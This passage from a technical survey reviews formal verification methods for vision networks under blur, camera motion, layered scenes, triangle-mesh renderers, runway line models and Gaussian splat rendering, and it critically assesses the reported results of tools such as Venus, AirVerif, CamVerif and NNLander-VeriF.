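Fitting several lines jointly is difficult because the position of one affects where the others matter. Batten and colleagues divided the parameter range into one part per line and fitted each line closely to the samples in its own part, while keeping it on the correct side of the samples everywhere else. Lipschitz optimisation then supplied the shift, as in DeepG. They report that their method settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

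### Blur and camera shake

Blur needs no fitting, because a blurred pixel is a weighted sum of the original pixels around it. The grid of weights is called a kernel. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) makes each weight a linear function of a strength z between 0 and 1. For a diagonal shake across three pixels, the centre has weight 1 − 2z/3 and its two diagonal neighbours have weight z/3 each, so the result goes from the original photograph at z = 0 to an equal average of the three pixels at z = 1. Since the photograph is fixed, every output pixel is linear in z, and one added layer describes the whole range of blurs exactly. Any counterexample the verifier finds is therefore an image that this blur can produce.

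With only one input to split, the verifier Venus settled every instance on two sets of networks for which Brückner and Lomuscio give full results. The larger network is a CIFAR-10 classifier with 11.7 million parameters. With a three-pixel kernel at full strength, Venus certified between 35 and 42 of 50 photographs, depending on the direction of the shake. With a nine-pixel kernel, it certified 17 to 21 and found failures on all the others. Sharpening caused far fewer failures, with 40 of 50 certified at nine pixels. Direction mattered more on MNIST, where Venus certified 36 of 45 instances for a nine-pixel shake at 90 degrees but only 13 at 135 degrees.

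In 2022, Mziou-Sallami and Adjed proposed a more general method that covers every kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1. It gives each pixel the range from the darkest to the brightest value in its neighbourhood. Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented the method and could not certify a single instance. These ranges again treat pixels as independent of one another, and they include shapes that no blur would create.

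The strength z sets how strongly the blur shows over the sharp picture, not how far the camera moves. At z = 0.3, the nine-pixel kernel produces a sharp picture with a faint nine-pixel smear over it, as if the camera had stayed still for most of the exposure and then jerked. A steady shake across three pixels needs a different kernel and its own proof. The method also applies the same kernel everywhere in the picture, which is reasonable for a camera that turns slightly but not for one that moves sideways, because sideways movement blurs near objects more than distant ones.

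### A camera in front of a flat surface

When a camera turns to the side, a square sign becomes a trapezium in the picture. Rotation, scaling, shear and shift all keep parallel lines parallel, so no combination of them can produce this shape. A *homography* can. It is the exact relation between two views of the same flat surface through pinhole cameras, and Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend the fitted bounds to it. The homography is a 3 × 3 matrix:

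H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K₀⁻¹

The factors apply from right to left. K₀ holds the first camera's focal length and image centre, both in pixels, and its inverse turns a pixel of the photograph into the direction of the ray that reached it. The surface consists of all points X with n·X + d = 0, where n is perpendicular to the surface and d fixes its distance from the first camera. For a second camera, turned by the rotation R and displaced by an amount described by t, the same point has the coordinates RX + t. On the surface, −n·X/d equals 1, so multiplying t by this quantity changes nothing:

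RX + t = (R − t nᵀ/d)X

One matrix therefore moves every point of the surface. The distance along the ray is unknown, but it only scales the result, and the final division by depth removes that scale. K then projects the point into the second picture. If the camera only turns, t is zero, and with the same camera for both views the formula reduces to KRK⁻¹. This version doesn't depend on the surface, so it is correct for any scene, flat or not.

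To colour pixel (u, v) of the new picture, the method applies the inverse matrix, which gives a position (u₀, v₀) in the photograph, and interpolates between the four pixels around it. For a turn to the side by an angle ψ, called yaw, the equations of Durand and colleagues simplify to

u₀ = x_c + f·tan(α + ψ)

v₀ = y_c + (v − y_c)·cos α / cos(α + ψ)

Here f is the focal length, (x_c, y_c) is the image centre, and α is the sideways angle of the pixel's ray, with tan α = (u − x_c)/f. Suppose a picture is 32 pixels wide, the focal length is 50 pixels, and the camera turns by 5 degrees. The centre pixel then takes its colour from a point 4.4 columns away, and a pixel ten columns to the right takes its colour from a point 4.6 columns further out. This uneven movement creates the perspective effect.

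The tangent grows without limit as α + ψ approaches 90 degrees. At the critical angle ψ = arctan(f/(u − x_c)), the pixel's ray is parallel to the original image plane, so the photograph cannot contain what lies in that direction. The function jumps there and has no Lipschitz constant, so the proof fails if the range includes this angle. Durand and colleagues found critical angles between 72 and 90 degrees for their images, far outside the ranges they tested. Motion along the viewing axis has a similar critical distance.

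Within the safe range, the procedure follows Batten and colleagues, with two lines for each bound. If LB is the fitted lower bound and G the true pixel value, the violation is J = LB − G. Lipschitz optimisation gives an estimate Ĵ of the maximum violation with tolerance ε, so the valid bound is LB − (Ĵ + ε). By the chain rule, the Lipschitz constant is the slope of the fitted line plus, for each image direction, the steepest change of brightness in the photograph times the greatest speed of u₀ or v₀. For yaw, u₀ moves at f/cos²(α + ψ) pixels per radian, which is greatest at one end of the range.

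Leaving out any part of this sum can make the constant too small, and the calculated maximum may then understate the true violation. Durand and colleagues' certificates depend on their code being right, but the team added the slope term only in April 2026, as a correction, and does not state whether it changed the published results.

The new implementation improves speed more than precision. On plain rotations of up to 5 degrees, which Batten and colleagues' method also handles, it reduced the time for one CIFAR-10 image from 910 to 99 seconds and tightened the bounds by 1%. At 20 degrees the bounds were 7% tighter.

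### What the camera-motion results show

Durand and colleagues adapted Venus to accept several lines per pixel and used it to test networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset. The table gives the percentage of images for which Venus proved that the network's answer stays correct.

| Camera change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
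| Yaw, 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The degrees and metres depend on an assumed camera. The MNIST digits have no known camera distance, so Durand and colleagues chose focal lengths that made the changes look reasonable. Their translation formulas also assume that the picture lies on the ground in front of a level camera. Moving sideways then shears the picture, because nearby ground shifts more than distant ground. This shear is correct for a runway or a road marking, but an upright sign facing the camera would slide across the image without changing shape.

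On MNIST, the certified share falls from 76% for yaw of up to 1 degree to 25% for up to 5 degrees and 0% for up to 10. The decline could come from wrong answers at larger angles, from bounds that loosen as the range grows, or from both. Durand and colleagues name input splitting as the usual remedy for loose bounds but report no results with it. Mohapatra and colleagues certified one MNIST network for rotations of up to 0.6 degrees on average without splitting and 46 degrees with it. The zero at 10 degrees is therefore weak evidence that the network fails there.

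The zeros for road signs also need careful interpretation. Durand and colleagues report 178 timeouts for this network, out of 600 combinations of image and camera change. A timeout means the verifier reached no answer, so it isn't evidence that the network is weak. But even if the network is robust in all 178 cases, at least 70% of the combinations remain uncertified for another reason. The number of timeouts is also uncertain, because a longer table in the supplement marks timeouts in brackets and shows none for this network.

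The remaining cases do not prove failure under camera motion either. As with MetaRoom, a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces, so a researcher would have to reproduce the error at an actual angle or distance to confirm it. Still, the most likely explanation is that these road-sign networks are fragile. Durand and colleagues point out that the 2023 and 2025 competitions had already given evidence that the networks are not robust even to simple pixel noise.

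The tolerance ε, 0.01 in these runs, adds to the difficulty because the method moves every bound outwards by roughly this amount after finding the violation. The verifier must also account for small, independent errors in each pixel, much as for a pixel ball with a radius of 2.5/255. A network that handles camera motion well but is sensitive to pixel noise could therefore fail the test.

This may matter for the runway study, the paper's example of a real application. Durand and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether a runway is visible, a low-risk task they chose in line with recommendations from aviation regulators. The network takes 32 × 32 images from a dataset of landing approaches and classified 594 of 656 test images correctly. The method certified 16% of the tested images for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

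The result for 10 centimetres is surprisingly low. If the camera is 50 metres above the ground, this shift moves the ground by at most about 0.03 pixels in a 32-row image. Even at a sharp edge between black and white, a pixel's value changes by only about 0.03, and most pixels change much less. If the runway study used the same tolerance as the benchmarks, the added slack was comparable to the effect of the movement and may have determined the result in many cases. The network had no robustness training, so it may also be fragile to changes this small. A run with a smaller ε would help separate the two explanations.

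Durand and colleagues call their method the first general framework for formally verifying 3D projective transforms. In the conference abstract, but not in the paper itself, they also claim the first formal verification of a vision-based landing system under 3D perturbations. This second claim is hard to defend, partly because a runway classifier is only one part of a landing system. There is also earlier work. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) describes an earlier tool, NNLander-VeriF, that derives formal constraints on images from a continuous range of camera poses. Li and colleagues had also passed bounds on a moving camera through a photorealistic renderer in 2025, and Hu and colleagues had produced statistical certificates against camera motion from 2022 on. It seems fair to claim, more narrowly, that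 earlier formal methods for camera motion relied on a model of the scene, while this one needs only a photograph, the camera's focal length and the position of a plane.

### Several moving objects in one picture

A homography moves the whole picture as one sheet. In many scenes, objects move separately, and Estornell and colleagues handle this by cutting the picture into layers. Each layer has a colour image Yᵢ and a mask αᵢ, which is 1 where the object covers a pixel, 0 where it does not, and in between at its edges. With a background Y₀ and two objects, the second in front of the first, the finished picture is

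Y = (1 − α₂)·[(1 − α₁)·Y₀ + α₁·Y₁] + α₂·Y₂

This is *alpha blending*, the standard way of stacking partly transparent pictures. Before blending, each object's image and mask are transformed to match the object's movement. In Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms, two angles determine the whole picture. The upper arm rotates by its joint angle θ₁. The lower arm rotates by θ₂ and, because it hangs from the end of the upper arm, also shifts by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the upper arm's length in pixels.

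DeepG supplies linear bounds on each object's colours and mask, and CROWN bounds the products in the blending formula. Keeping the bounds linear matters here too. Suppose an object with brightness 0.2 covers between 30% and 50% of a pixel in front of a white background. The pixel's value is 1 − 0.8α, which lies between 0.60 and 0.76. If the verifier bounds the object's and background's contributions separately, it ignores that one grows as the other shrinks, and the range widens to between 0.56 and 0.80.

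Estornell and colleagues then follow the system through time. The controller π receives the picture o(x) of the current state x and chooses an action, and the dynamics f give the next state:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(o(xₜ)))

The analysis starts from a range of states, such as an arm angle between 40 and 45 degrees. It bounds the pictures these states can produce, then the actions the controller can take in response, and finally the states that can follow. This gives a box that contains every reachable state, which becomes the starting range for the next step. Each box also contains some states the system cannot reach, and the errors accumulate because the next step starts from these states too.

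The experiments use three standard control problems: Acrobot, a pendulum, and CartPole, in which a cart moves to balance a pole. Estornell and colleagues trained a controller with six fully connected layers for each problem and image size, using colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. They obtained useful boxes for several time steps in all three problems. The boxes loosened with time, most for the angle of Acrobot's lower arm. Estornell and colleagues do not prove a safety property, such as the pole staying upright.

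Bounding the largest pictures took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum, 17.3 for CartPole and 26.2 for Acrobot. These pictures have a hundred times as many pixels as the 10 × 10 ones but took only 7 to 36 times as long. The boxes tended to be looser at higher resolution, but the experiments don't show why, because each image size had its own controller and some controllers may behave less predictably.

The method requires a model of the dynamics and a scene that separates into known objects, both of which are available in a simulator. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that using the results for a real system would require further guarantees about how the simulation relates to that system.

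### What one photograph leaves out

When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more in the picture than distant ones, an effect called parallax. Suppose a stop sign stands 20 metres away, a wall stands 40 metres away, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the camera moves 10 centimetres sideways, the sign shifts by 5 pixels and the wall by 2.5. A homography for the plane of the sign shifts both by 5 pixels. This puts the wall in the wrong place, so a network that uses the background receives a picture the camera would not have taken. A certificate that uses a homography for a moving camera therefore applies to the real scene only if the flat surface fills nearly the whole picture or the movement is tiny compared with the distances.

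The same movement uncovers a 10-centimetre-wide strip of wall behind the sign. The photograph has no pixels for this strip, and no formula can supply them. Layers let the sign and the wall move by different amounts, but someone still has to fill in the wall behind the sign. A simulator can render the strip because its scene model includes the wall. Moving closer also reveals detail the photograph never recorded, such as small print on the sign, whereas enlarging the photograph only stretches its existing pixels.

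A formula on one photograph also gets some lighting effects wrong. Rotating the picture of an object also rotates its shading and shadow, although the sun has not moved. Changing the brightness of every pixel by the same rule can represent a longer exposure or a uniformly darker sky, but not a shadow that moves across the road during the afternoon. Highlights on a reflective sign change with the viewing angle, and even an exact homography does not reproduce this because it only moves existing colours to new positions.

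Even when the camera only turns, the program has to fill in pixels at the borders that the photograph doesn't contain. With a width of 32 pixels and a focal length of 50, a yaw of 5 degrees leaves nearly five columns without data, and 10 degrees leaves about nine. Filling them with black is harmless on MNIST, where the background is already black. On CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of the images for yaw of up to 2.5 degrees with black borders, and 42% when they repeated or mirrored the edge. For yaw of up to 5 degrees, they certified between 7% and 9% with every type of border. A wider original photograph would avoid the problem for a camera that turns, because the network's input could be cropped from the middle and the margin could supply the missing columns.

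## Exact camera models for scenes made of triangles and lines

A verifier that has a model of the scene can calculate parallax and newly uncovered surfaces directly. If the scene consists of flat triangles or a few lines, it can do this without fitting any bounds. Rounding makes the image change in jumps, but this also helps the verifier, because the image stays exactly the same between jumps.

### Positions that give the same picture

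An *image-invariant region* is a set of camera positions from which the camera captures identical images. Habeeb and colleagues built the tool AirVerif around such regions to check whether a camera-guided vehicle always reaches a target area without a collision. AirVerif uses the small renderer described above, in which the camera moves but never turns.

Suppose a triangle's corner has the sideways position x₀, the camera has the sideways position xₚ, and the corner lies at depth D. With focal length l and pixel width w, the corner lands in the pixel column

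a = ⌊l(x₀ − xₚ)/(wD)⌋

where the brackets stand for rounding down. The column stays the same as long as the value inside the brackets is at least a and less than a + 1. Solving for the camera's position gives

x₀ − (a + 1)wD/l < xₚ ≤ x₀ − a·wD/l

so the camera can move sideways within an interval of width wD/l and the corner stays in its column. The rows give a vertical interval in the same way, and the two intervals form a rectangle. Each of the triangle's corners has such a rectangle, and the picture stays the same wherever all three overlap. The rectangles shrink as the camera gets closer, so the full region looks like a pyramid with its tip cut off.

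This works because the renderer moves each corner to the edge of its pixel before it fills in the triangle, so the corner's exact position within the pixel has no effect. In a scene with many triangles, the conditions for all corners must hold at once. The same corners must also stay in view, and the same edges must cross the border of the picture. Multiplying by D makes the inequalities for a corner's pixel linear in the camera's position, so standard solvers can handle them.

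The drone in AirVerif's experiments has a camera with a focal length of 35 mm and 49 × 49 pixels, each about 0.51 mm wide and 0.38 mm high. For a single corner ten metres away, the region is 14.6 cm wide and 10.9 cm high. It is longer in the viewing direction, because a corner 20 pixels from the centre moves outwards by one pixel only when the camera advances about half a metre. With 100 corners at this distance, 100 vertical boundaries fall within every 14.6 cm, and the average region is only about 1.5 mm wide and 1.1 mm high. Increasing the resolution to 1,920 × 1,080 pixels on the same sensor would also shrink the regions, so that the same area would contain about 860 times as many.

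Every camera position within a region gives the network the same input, so the output is also the same. One ordinary run of the network therefore covers infinitely many positions, and the verifier doesn't need to propagate bounds through the network or have access to its weights. The network can have any size or architecture. The only difficulty is the number of regions.

### Following a drone through the regions

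The drone's network takes a camera image of a road and outputs left, straight or right. The drone then flies in that direction until the camera takes the next picture. In most experiments, it starts somewhere in a 1 cm cube and must cross a plane 9.5 metres ahead without hitting a tree or another obstacle.

AirVerif's basic algorithm uses the solver Z3 to find a position in the cube. It computes the region around this position, renders one image and runs the network once. It then uses Z3 to find a position outside the existing regions, and repeats these steps until the regions cover the cube. Each region moves as a block in the direction given by the network's output. If the space the block sweeps through touches a triangle, the algorithm reports a collision. Otherwise it divides the block into regions again at its new location and continues until every block has crossed the target plane.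 The search must end because each step moves the drone at least a fixed distance closer to the plane. The answer is exact for this model because every block contains only positions the drone can reach.

The number of blocks can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A second algorithm therefore merges regions in which the network gives the same command, even if the pictures differ, and moves their convex hull as one block. The hull may include positions the drone cannot reach, so a collision may be a false alarm. To check, the algorithm traces the colliding part backwards and keeps only what lies in the original regions at each step. The collision is real if some of that part traces back to the starting cube. Otherwise the search continues, so the final answer is again exact.

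Habeeb and colleagues ran both algorithms on 18 combinations of scene and starting position. With a 30-minute limit, the basic algorithm proved two scenes safe, found collisions in seven cases and ran out of time in nine. They describe it as effective in scenes with around 100 triangles. Its collision results fit that description, including one collision found in a scene with 286 triangles. But both scenes it proved safe have fewer than 40 edges, and it ran out of time on a scene with 66 edges.

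The merging algorithm had no time limit and settled all 18 cases, with 11 proofs and 7 collisions. Each case took between 32 seconds and 45 minutes. In the largest scene, Z3 could not finish listing the pictures for a full starting cube, so the proof covers a block with a quarter of the cube's volume.

Region-based search is also useful for finding rare failures. Habeeb and colleagues compared it with simulated flights from random starting points, beginning both methods with cases in which the network steered towards an obstacle. In seven cases with few collisions, half an hour of simulation found none, while the region search found between 1 and 12. In two scenes where collisions were common, simulation found more than the region search, with 23 against 8 in one scene and 15 against 3 in the other.

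The fixed camera direction is a serious simplification for a drone. On the command "left", the modeled drone slides diagonally at 30 degrees while its camera keeps facing straight ahead. Habeeb and colleagues propose giving each region its own camera angle, which works if the change of angle at each step is known. An uncertain angle is harder to handle because it introduces sines and products into the inequalities, so the regions are no longer polyhedra.

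### Interval images

Many of AirVerif's regions differ by only a few pixels that have no effect on the network's command. In November 2024, Habeeb and colleagues published a method that avoids listing every region. Their tool, CamVerif, computes one *interval image* for a whole block of camera positions, with a lowest and highest value for each colour channel of each pixel.

CamVerif first finds every picture the camera can take of each triangle separately from within the block. It does this using invariant regions, which are far fewer for a single triangle than for the whole scene. Suppose 100 triangles each add one vertical and one horizontal boundary to a slice of the block. Together, these boundaries cut the slice into 101 × 101 = 10,201 regions, but each triangle's own two boundaries cut it into only four, or 400 in total for all the triangles.

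For each triangle and pixel, CamVerif records the ranges of possible colours and depths. If the triangle misses the pixel from some camera positions, the colour range includes the background and the depth range extends to infinity. To merge the triangles, CamVerif finds the smallest upper limit on depth at each pixel and drops every triangle whose lower limit is greater.

In the earlier example with the red and green triangles, this rule gives different results at the two pixels. At the first pixel, the red triangle's depth lies between 10 and 10.5. The green triangle covers the pixel from only some camera positions, so its depth runs from 20 to infinity. Since 20 is greater than 10.5, CamVerif drops the green triangle. At the second pixel, both triangles' depths have infinite upper limits, so CamVerif has to keep both triangles and the background.

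The depth ranges lose some information because they don't record that all depths change together when the camera moves forward. If the block is 1 cm deep, every depth range is at least 1 cm wide, and CamVerif can't determine which of two surfaces less than 1 cm apart is in front, even if it is always the same one. This hardly matters for trees and houses, but it would matter for a line on a floor if the scene model represents the line as a separate triangle just above the floor.

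The soundness proof also holds only for triangles of a single colour, because the algorithm as printed gives every pixel of a triangle the colour of its first corner. But the scene format permits a different colour at each corner. AirVerif has a related gap where the border of the view cuts through a triangle and creates a new corner. As the camera moves, this corner slides along the triangle's side, and its blend of colours can change even while it stays within the same pixel.

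CamVerif uses α,β-CROWN to check, for each of the three commands, whether any image within the interval image's ranges could lead the network to choose it. CamVerif then moves the block in every direction that remains possible. If the block hits something, CamVerif traces the collision back to the last point where several commands were possible and checks smaller pieces of the block there. If repeated splitting is inconclusive, it falls back on invariant regions. In principle, CamVerif therefore always reaches the correct answer for scenes with single-colour triangles.

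Habeeb and colleagues tested both tools on the drone and on a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. The table shows some of the scenes that CamVerif proved safe. The last column gives the share of commands that the interval images ruled out.

| Scene | Edges | Distance | AirVerif | CamVerif | Commands ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 min | 3 min | 67% |
| Road 2 | 39 | 10.5 m | 2 min | 3.2 h | 49% |
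| Road 6 | 336 | 10.5 m | 17 min | 12 min | 67% |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | no answer | 48 min | 64% |
| Warehouse 5 | 50,376 | 10.5 m | no answer | 36 h | 12% |
| London 1 | 68,400 | 10.5 m | no answer | 82 h | 0% |
| London 2 | 95,850 | 10.5 m | no answer | 76 h | 0.4% |

Over distances of up to 10.5 metres, CamVerif settled all 28 cases. AirVerif did not finish 13 of them, including every scene with more than 700 edges. For the scene with buildings, AirVerif spent over nine hours on the starting cube alone and found only 22 regions. But precise regions can be the better choice in small scenes. AirVerif was faster on 12 of the 15 cases that both tools finished. In the second road scene, CamVerif had to check 240 pieces to dismiss three false alarms.

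The London scenes, which come from OpenStreetMap data, are the largest in the experiments, but they provide almost no evidence about the network. In the first one, the interval images ruled out none of the 1,209 commands that CamVerif considered, and no path hit anything. The drone would therefore be safe there whichever of the three commands the network chose. The proofs for scenes such as the buildings provide more evidence because they rule out most commands.

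Longer distances were a problem even for CamVerif. In five scenes with a target 25.5 metres away, it had found neither a proof nor a confirmed collision after 20 hours. Real flights would probably be harder, because the model seems to take very long steps. In the first road scene, CamVerif covers 10.5 metres in 12 steps. The real drone takes a picture about every 33 milliseconds, so it would have to fly at about 95 km/h to cover that distance in 12 steps. At a lower speed, it would need more steps.

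### A runway as part of the network

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) reduces the scene to the two edge lines of a runway and expresses the camera model as ReLU layers. The image is black and white, and a pixel has the value 1 if a runway line passes through it. As with the colour changes on a photograph, the new layers go in front of the network under test, and a standard verifier processes both as one network. The network under test here is a controller that steers a landing aircraft.

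The main obstacle is that perspective involves division and sines, which a ReLU network can only approximate. Santa Cruz and Shoukry move these operations out of the network by changing the coordinates. They describe the aircraft's state by where the two ends of a runway line appear in the image, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), instead of by altitude, distance and pitch. The remaining step is to determine which pixels the line between these points crosses.

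Take one edge of a pixel, from A to B. The line crosses it if the ends of the runway line lie on opposite sides of the line through A and B, and A and B lie on opposite sides of the runway line. For the first end of the runway line, the side is the sign of

O₁ = ζ₁(A_y − B_y) + ζ₂(B_x − A_x) + A_xB_y − A_yB_x

and O₂ is the same expression with ζ₃ and ζ₄. Since A and B are fixed, both are linear in the new coordinates. For the corner A, the side is the sign of

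O₃ = (ζ₃ − ζ₁)A_y − (ζ₄ − ζ₂)A_x + ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃

and O₄ uses B instead. The last two terms are products of inputs, so Santa Cruz and Shoukry introduce a fifth coordinate, ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, which makes O₃ and O₄ linear too.

For example, if the line runs from (1, 1) to (5, 4) and the pixel edge from (3, 2) to (3, 3), then O₁ = 2 and O₂ = −2, while O₃ = −2 and O₄ = 2. The signs differ within each pair, so the line crosses the edge, at a height of 2.5. The network compares signs with the expression |a + b| − |a| − |b|, which is zero if a and b have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs. Checking all four edges of a pixel against one line takes 68 ReLUs, so each line takes 17,408 for a 16 × 16 image and would take 141 million for a 1,920 × 1,080 image.

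A pure ReLU network can't reproduce the camera's images exactly, although Santa Cruz and Shoukry claim that these layers do. Its output changes continuously with its input, while a black-and-white pixel jumps between 0 and 1. Either a further step has to turn the test values into 0 or 1, or the pixel takes grey values near the jump, which the modelled camera never produces. The fifth coordinate, ζ₅, can also loosen the verifier's bounds. If the verifier works with boxes in the new coordinates, a box includes combinations that no aircraft position produces, because ζ₅ doesn't match the other four coordinates.

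### The landing case study

To reason about a whole flight, NNLander-VeriF divides the new coordinate space into boxes and builds a map of which boxes the aircraft can reach from each box in one step. The map is valid if the controller's output anywhere in a box is within μ of its output at the centre. The method raises μ to the largest value for which the safety property still holds on the map. The verifier then checks that, in each box, the actual controller stays within this limit. A failed check may be a false alarm, so the method is sound but not complete.

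In the experiment, an aircraft flies at 25 metres per second towards a runway 40 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. The controller has two layers of 128 neurons, reads a 16 × 16 image and sets how fast the pitch changes. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the space into 4,096 boxes and found a limit of μ = 1.1. Building and checking a map took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds, and verifying the network took an average of 76 seconds per box. At this rate, verifying the network for all the boxes would take 3.6 days. Santa Cruz and Shoukry conclude that the network is safe, but they report times for at most 600 boxes.

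The property tested in this experiment is much weaker than a safe landing. The aircraft must avoid one state, 800 metres along the runway axis at an altitude of 200 metres with a pitch of 1 radian, or 57 degrees. The check of the map covers 20 steps, or two seconds and 50 metres of flight. The limit on the controller is also loose, because a value of 1.1 allows the pitch rate to deviate by up to 63 degrees per second. The paper mentions more useful properties, such as touching down with level pitch or before the end of the runway, but the experiment does not test them.

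The model also leaves out almost everything a pilot would see, including grass, the horizon, shadows, markings and other aircraft, and the experiment fixes the aircraft's heading and speed. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the lack of image noise and poor scaling with the number of pixels as limitations. Estornell and colleagues say the method gains its rigor by handling only one type of change, a combined rotation and shift.

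### Certified estimates in a cluttered picture

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, use a later version of the runway model, which allows other objects in the image, to check a network that estimates the aircraft's position. They divide the possible states into small boxes. For each box, they calculate which pixels the runway lines can occupy and blank the rest, which removes most of the clutter. A second filter then tests whether the remaining lines form a runway as seen from somewhere in that box.

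The boxes that pass both filters give a set of possible states. If the network's estimate lies in this set, the system keeps the estimate. Otherwise, it uses the centre of the set. The error cannot exceed the size of the set, however badly the network performs. As in AirVerif, nobody has to verify the network itself. The guarantee fails if clutter covers pixels near the runway lines or if something else in the picture looks like a runway.

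*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the approach to all three coordinates and all three angles of the camera. It also replaces the runway with any flat object made of polygons, and its example is a stop sign made of eight polygons. The estimator's error is bounded as long as the sign is fully visible and the black-and-white image differs from the ideal one in only a limited number of pixels. Camera poses that produce the same image must also lie close together because, as explained earlier, no network can tell them apart. A plain octagon looks the same after a turn of 45 degrees, so the permitted range of angles would have to exclude such turns.

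Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the estimator on pictures of a traffic sign from an event-based camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness, and report that the errors stayed within the certified bound. With an ordinary camera, the method would need another program to extract a clean black-and-white outline of the sign, and the guarantee would hold only if this outline were accurate enough.

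### Scenes, cameras and exactness

Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that AirVerif, by Habeeb and colleagues, handles only collections of triangles. Habeeb and colleagues object that Santa Cruz and Shoukry's NNLander-VeriF handles only a black-and-white runway with a basic shape.

| Tool | Largest scene tested | Camera freedom | Image | Answer for the modelled scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirVerif | 286 triangles | position | 49×49, colour | exact |
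| CamVerif | 95,850 edges | position | 49×49, colour | exact in principle, after refinement |
| NNLander-VeriF | two lines | position and pitch | 16×16, black and white | sound, with possible false alarms |

Of the three, CamVerif handles the richest scenes, and only NNLander-VeriF lets the camera turn. It can do so because its scene has just two lines, whose end points are few enough to serve as coordinates, unlike the thousands of corners in a richer scene.

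All three assume a known scene that doesn't change. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) classifies the environment in this line of work as deterministic. A proof for a street with one parked van doesn't cover the same street after the van leaves or the lighting changes.

"Exact" refers to the renderer, not to a real camera. Invariant regions exist only because the renderer rounds corners to whole pixels. On a real sensor, moving a black-and-white edge by a hundredth of a pixel changes a pixel's brightness by two or three of the 256 levels, so the invariant regions would be far too small to use. Interval images don't depend in the same way on the image staying exactly the same, but CamVerif currently uses invariant regions to compute them.

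Habeeb and colleagues suggest that engineers could use urban reconstruction methods to build triangle models of real test tracks. These models would have realistic shapes, but surface detail would still require many triangles, because each triangle gets its colours from its corners. A wall of 1,000 bricks with visible joints needs at least 2,000 triangles for the bricks alone, whereas a production engine would draw two triangles and cover them with a photograph.

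## Bounding photorealistic renderers: Gaussian splats and radiance fields

A computer can learn two kinds of scene model from photographs, which avoids the need to model each brick with two triangles. A *Gaussian splat* scene consists of many coloured, partly transparent blobs that fade towards their edges. A *neural radiance field*, or NeRF, stores the scene in neural networks that return an opacity and a colour for any point in space. Training adjusts the blobs or networks until the rendered pictures match photographs taken from known camera positions. *PRIMU* (2025), a paper on estimating errors in splat scenes, says that both models have high visual quality, but that splats render faster and describe the scene more explicitly.

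In March 2025, Li and colleagues published a way to carry linear bounds through a splat renderer. Later that year, the same five researchers extended it to NeRF in a NeurIPS paper (Ji et al.) and used the resulting abstract images to verify networks. Most rendering steps need only standard bounds, but three need new ones.

### From a blob to a pixel

Each blob has a centre μ, an opacity o between 0 and 1, a colour c, and a 3 × 3 covariance matrix Σ that describes its size, shape and orientation. A toy bulldozer takes about 44,000 blobs and a real garden about 524,000. To colour pixel u for a camera at position T with rotation R, the renderer works in four steps:

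1. It expresses each blob in the camera's coordinates. The centre becomes R(μ − T), whose third entry is the depth d, and the covariance becomes RΣRᵀ.
2. It projects the blob onto the image. Perspective division gives the centre's position m in the image. A matrix J, which approximates perspective near the blob's centre by a linear map, gives a 2 × 2 covariance S = JRΣRᵀJᵀ.
3. It calculates how strongly the blob covers the pixel: a = o·exp(−½(u − m)ᵀS⁻¹(u − m)).
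4. It sorts the blobs by depth and adds up their colours. Each blob contributes a·c, multiplied by (1 − a) for every blob in front of it.

The first two steps use only additions, multiplications and divisions by a positive depth. CROWN has linear bounds for these operations and for the exponential in the third step. The remaining problems in a splat renderer are the inverse S⁻¹ and the sorting. The listing in the NeurIPS paper multiplies the covariance by R on one side only, which does not generally give a valid covariance. The preprint has the correct form, so this is probably a printing error.

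Standard splats can change colour with the viewing direction to approximate highlights, but Ji and colleagues simplify the renderer by giving each splat a single fixed colour. Their certificates for splat scenes therefore do not cover highlights that move as the camera moves. The NeRF version keeps this effect because its colour network takes the viewing direction as an input.

### Inverting the shape of a blob

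The usual formula for the inverse of a 2 × 2 matrix divides by the determinant. If the matrix has rows (A, B) and (C, D), the top-left entry of the inverse is D/(AD − BC). Suppose A lies between 0.60 and 0.90, D between 0.90 and 1.30, and B and C between −0.02 and 0.02. Since B and C are tiny, the entry is almost exactly 1/A, and its true range is 1.11 to 1.67. Interval arithmetic treats the D in the numerator and the D in the denominator as independent, so it returns a range of 0.77 to 2.41.

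Ji and colleagues avoid most of the division with a Taylor series. They choose a fixed reference matrix X₀ in the middle of the range, which a computer can invert exactly as usual, and write Δ = −(X − X₀)X₀⁻¹. Then

X⁻¹ = X₀⁻¹(I + Δ + Δ² + Δ³ + …)

which needs only additions and multiplications. If the verifier stops after the power k, the omitted terms add up to at most

‖X₀⁻¹‖·‖Δ‖ᵏ⁺¹/(1 − ‖Δ‖)

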